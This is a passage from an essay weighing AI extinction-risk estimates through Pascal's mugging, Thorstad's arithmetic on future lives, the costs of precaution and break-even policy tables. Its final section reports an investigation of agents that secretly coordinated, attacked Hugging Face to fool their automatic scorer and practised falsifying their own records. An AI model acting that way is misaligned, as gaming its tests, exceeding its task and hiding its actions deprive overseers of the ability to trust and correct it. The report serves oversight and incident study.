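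Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. The same calculation lowers very high estimates. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but she thinks there is a 40% chance that the argument is wrong and would put the risk at 2% in that case, her overall estimate should be about 60%.

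People can also disagree about how to combine estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk at about 1.6% and warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. For example, if two equally credible analyses give 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean is 1%, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher. The ordinary average is still the right one for calculating expected deaths, because it gives the higher estimate its full weight.

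### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that even if the probabilities are accepted, they should not be multiplied by the size of the harm. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and approaches Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. The mugger offers to return the next day with ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet if Pascal hands it over. Pascal refuses, but says there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that he finds such a large payment much harder to believe.

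The mugger claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal hands it over because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he loses only one.

If Pascal is reasoning correctly, anyone can demand action by describing a large enough disaster. But he was more careful at the start of the conversation, when he lowered the probability as the promise grew. If he had also found 1,000 quadrillion days a hundred times harder to believe than 10 quadrillion, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising his offer. This is a good defence against people who invent their numbers, but it doesn't help when a tiny probability is well founded.

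*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents a version of the problem without a dishonest mugger. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each later trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

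Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs has an unattractive feature. Under a "reckless" theory, someone may give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a "timid" theory, someone should sometimes turn down a slightly riskier gamble no matter how much bigger the prize is. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

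Timidity is hard to work out in detail, though it may sound like common sense. In one version, we ignore any probability below some threshold, so a tiny change in the odds can determine whether a grave danger counts at all. Another version limits how valuable the world can be. How much value a new life adds may then depend on how many good lives there have already been, including lives in ancient Egypt, which seem irrelevant to a decision today.

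Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses problems like these to defend acting on expected value. He grants that it seems fanatical to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a guaranteed modest amount, but argues that the ways of avoiding this have worse implications. He has since answered objections to the Egyptian argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Because he defends the theory as the one with the least bad implications, someone who finds Pascal's decision absurd can reasonably count that against it.

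### Is the danger from AI a tiny probability?

Most estimates of the danger from AI are not tiny. The superforecasters' median of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, is 38 trillion times the probability Pascal gave the mugger, and is similar to the risks that cities build flood defences against.

The threat to people alive today is also limited to about 8 billion deaths. If only those deaths counted, removing a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of extinction would be worth about $11 at the official American value of a life. To argue that the threat is larger, a speaker has to include future generations.

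A single donor's effect on the danger is tiny, though. If $10 billion lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, a $1,000 donation's proportional share of that reduction would be 1 in 100 billion. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such efforts to voting, where one person almost never decides the result. The comparison is reasonable because ten million such donations would together achieve the whole reduction. Handing wallets to muggers is different because even ten million wallets would probably achieve nothing.

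Pascal's mugging is a harder problem for arguments that count future lives. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it, rather than on magic. Anyone who wants to act on AI for the sake of 10¹⁶ future people needs a reason not to buy him the pint. At ordinary estimates of the risk, an argument based on the deaths of people alive today doesn't face this problem.

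### How many future lives are at stake?

Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI would seek power, also thinks that people have greatly overstated the value of preventing extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, then checks the arithmetic behind Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

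Bostrom multiplied a billion people per century by ten million centuries. This gives the number who could live if nothing ever wiped humanity out, but humanity could survive one danger and still be wiped out by the next. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, close to what several prominent longtermists estimate for this one. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% of surviving two and about 11% of surviving ten. Adding these chances over all future centuries gives an expected survival of only 4 centuries, or 4 billion future lives.

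With continuing danger, Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth much less than the 100 million lives he claimed. The last column applies Thorstad's method to a cut of that size in this century's risk alone:

| Risk per century | Expected future lives | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in Bostrom's figure | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |
| 0.1% | about 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
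| 1% | about 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 lives |

If humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, preventing one disaster saves fewer future lives. This contradicts the common view that a dangerous future makes it more important to reduce risk. Thorstad also cites demographers who expect birth rates to keep falling. If rates stay at about 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

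Longtermists can reply that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, a view known as the Time of Perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to 1 in a million per century after this one, the expected number of future lives would be about 10¹⁵, and the tiny cut in risk would again be worth about 10 million lives. Such a fall would require an extraordinary and lasting improvement in safety, so supporters have to explain how it would happen.

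Thorstad's correction weakens the argument that preventing extinction should come before nearly everything else. It has little effect on the calculations by Shulman and Thornley, who gave future generations no weight.

### What precaution costs

A pause could also lead to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented, though AI's benefits are as speculative as its danger. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually halve that number, as Jones supposed in his slides, a one-year delay could lead to 30 million more deaths. To save as many people alive today, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI prevented only 1% of deaths, a reduction of less than 0.01 points would be enough. Counting lost years of life instead of deaths would make the delay look somewhat less harmful, because most people who die of disease are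 older than average.

Precaution can also create dangers. If a government lets only a few companies train powerful models, their executives and the officials who supervise them may gain more power than anyone should have. At the extreme, such a rule could reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of an inescapable tyranny. Limits on open models could also stop outsiders from studying the systems they need to defend against.

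Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their alternative as "resilience" and better information, because drastic measures could make things worse if superintelligence never arrives. But a reader commenting below their 2024 essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

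Physicists have faced a similar problem. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York, some people asked whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* concedes that stricter limits on such risks might delay or prevent interesting experiments, but argues that nobody should assume every interesting experiment must go ahead and then use the risk assessment to justify it. Executives risk making the same mistake if they are certain that they must build superintelligence before a rival does.

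### Deciding without an exact number

A legislator who refuses to estimate the risk still has to vote. If she rejects the $10 billion programme only because the danger is too unlikely, then on the assumptions used earlier she is treating the chance of extinction as less than about 0.02%. She could instead reject it because she doubts it would work.

She may not need an exact probability. She can work out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, then ask whether credible estimates fall above or below that level. Suppose a long pause would remove a quarter of the risk and cost Americans $10 trillion in delayed benefits. Both of those numbers are invented, and the table values only American lives:

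| Measure | Break-even risk | Benefit at 0.38% | Benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk | 0.021% | $183 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| $10 trillion pause that removes 25% of the risk | 0.83% | $4.6 trillion | $36 trillion |

The programme passes under either group's median estimate, but the pause passes only if the AI experts are closer to the truth than the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a doubtful number is a poor basis for a drastic policy, but their objection is much weaker against a modest one. A government that can't settle on an estimate can start with measures that make sense across most of the range.

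*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. Its example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Someone judging by the visible faces might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But the evidence guarantees only one star among the six faces, so the "Belief" in a star is 1 in 6. Up to four faces could have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4 in 6. The gap between the two numbers shows how much the person doesn't know.

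Two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, even though one has strong evidence for that figure and the other has almost no evidence either way. Lohn proposes that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. A government could use the answers to decide whether to pay for protection now or for research first, but not to decide how much to spend.

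A precautionary rule can help, but a regulator can't enforce a limit on acceptable risk, such as one in a million, without estimating the risk. Such limits are common in areas like nuclear waste disposal and may be reasonable for the danger to one person, but a one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths.

A rule that depends on what a system does is easier to enforce. For example, a law could require a developer to stop using a model that escapes its test network until outsiders have checked the repairs. People would still have to decide which behaviour was serious enough to trigger the rule, but they could argue about something they had observed.

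### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can already check some claims about how AI agents behave. The fullest example is METR's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked for six days at OpenAI's offices, where they examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned.

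OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on tests of hacking ability. Some had tasks impossible to solve as set. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some also practised falsifying their own records, though the investigators found only small-scale tests of this. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under LessWrong's copy of the report.

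Several researchers told the investigators that the models involved in this attack had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

These findings make some steps in the argument for danger more credible because they show that AI agents can cooperate without permission and try to hide what they did. They don't show that an agent could keep itself running after its operators tried to remove it, or defeat a determined human response. Nobody can infer a probability of extinction from the misbehavior of 700 agents without guessing how much more capable later systems will be.

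The Breakthrough Journal's writers think the agents learned to cheat because their training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed. They stress that this happened in tests with the safeguards off, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Their explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring. If developers rewarded cheating without noticing, they could do so again with a more capable model. Also, about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with its safeguards on.

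METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say that any important omissions are marked. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse records too long for people to read. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also admit that when they made decisions about the report, they considered that companies might not invite investigators again. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. METR hadn't checked those findings.

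According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need to let outsiders run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. A commenter on LessWrong went further and wanted the law to make companies accept investigators after a serious incident, much as American airlines must after a crash.
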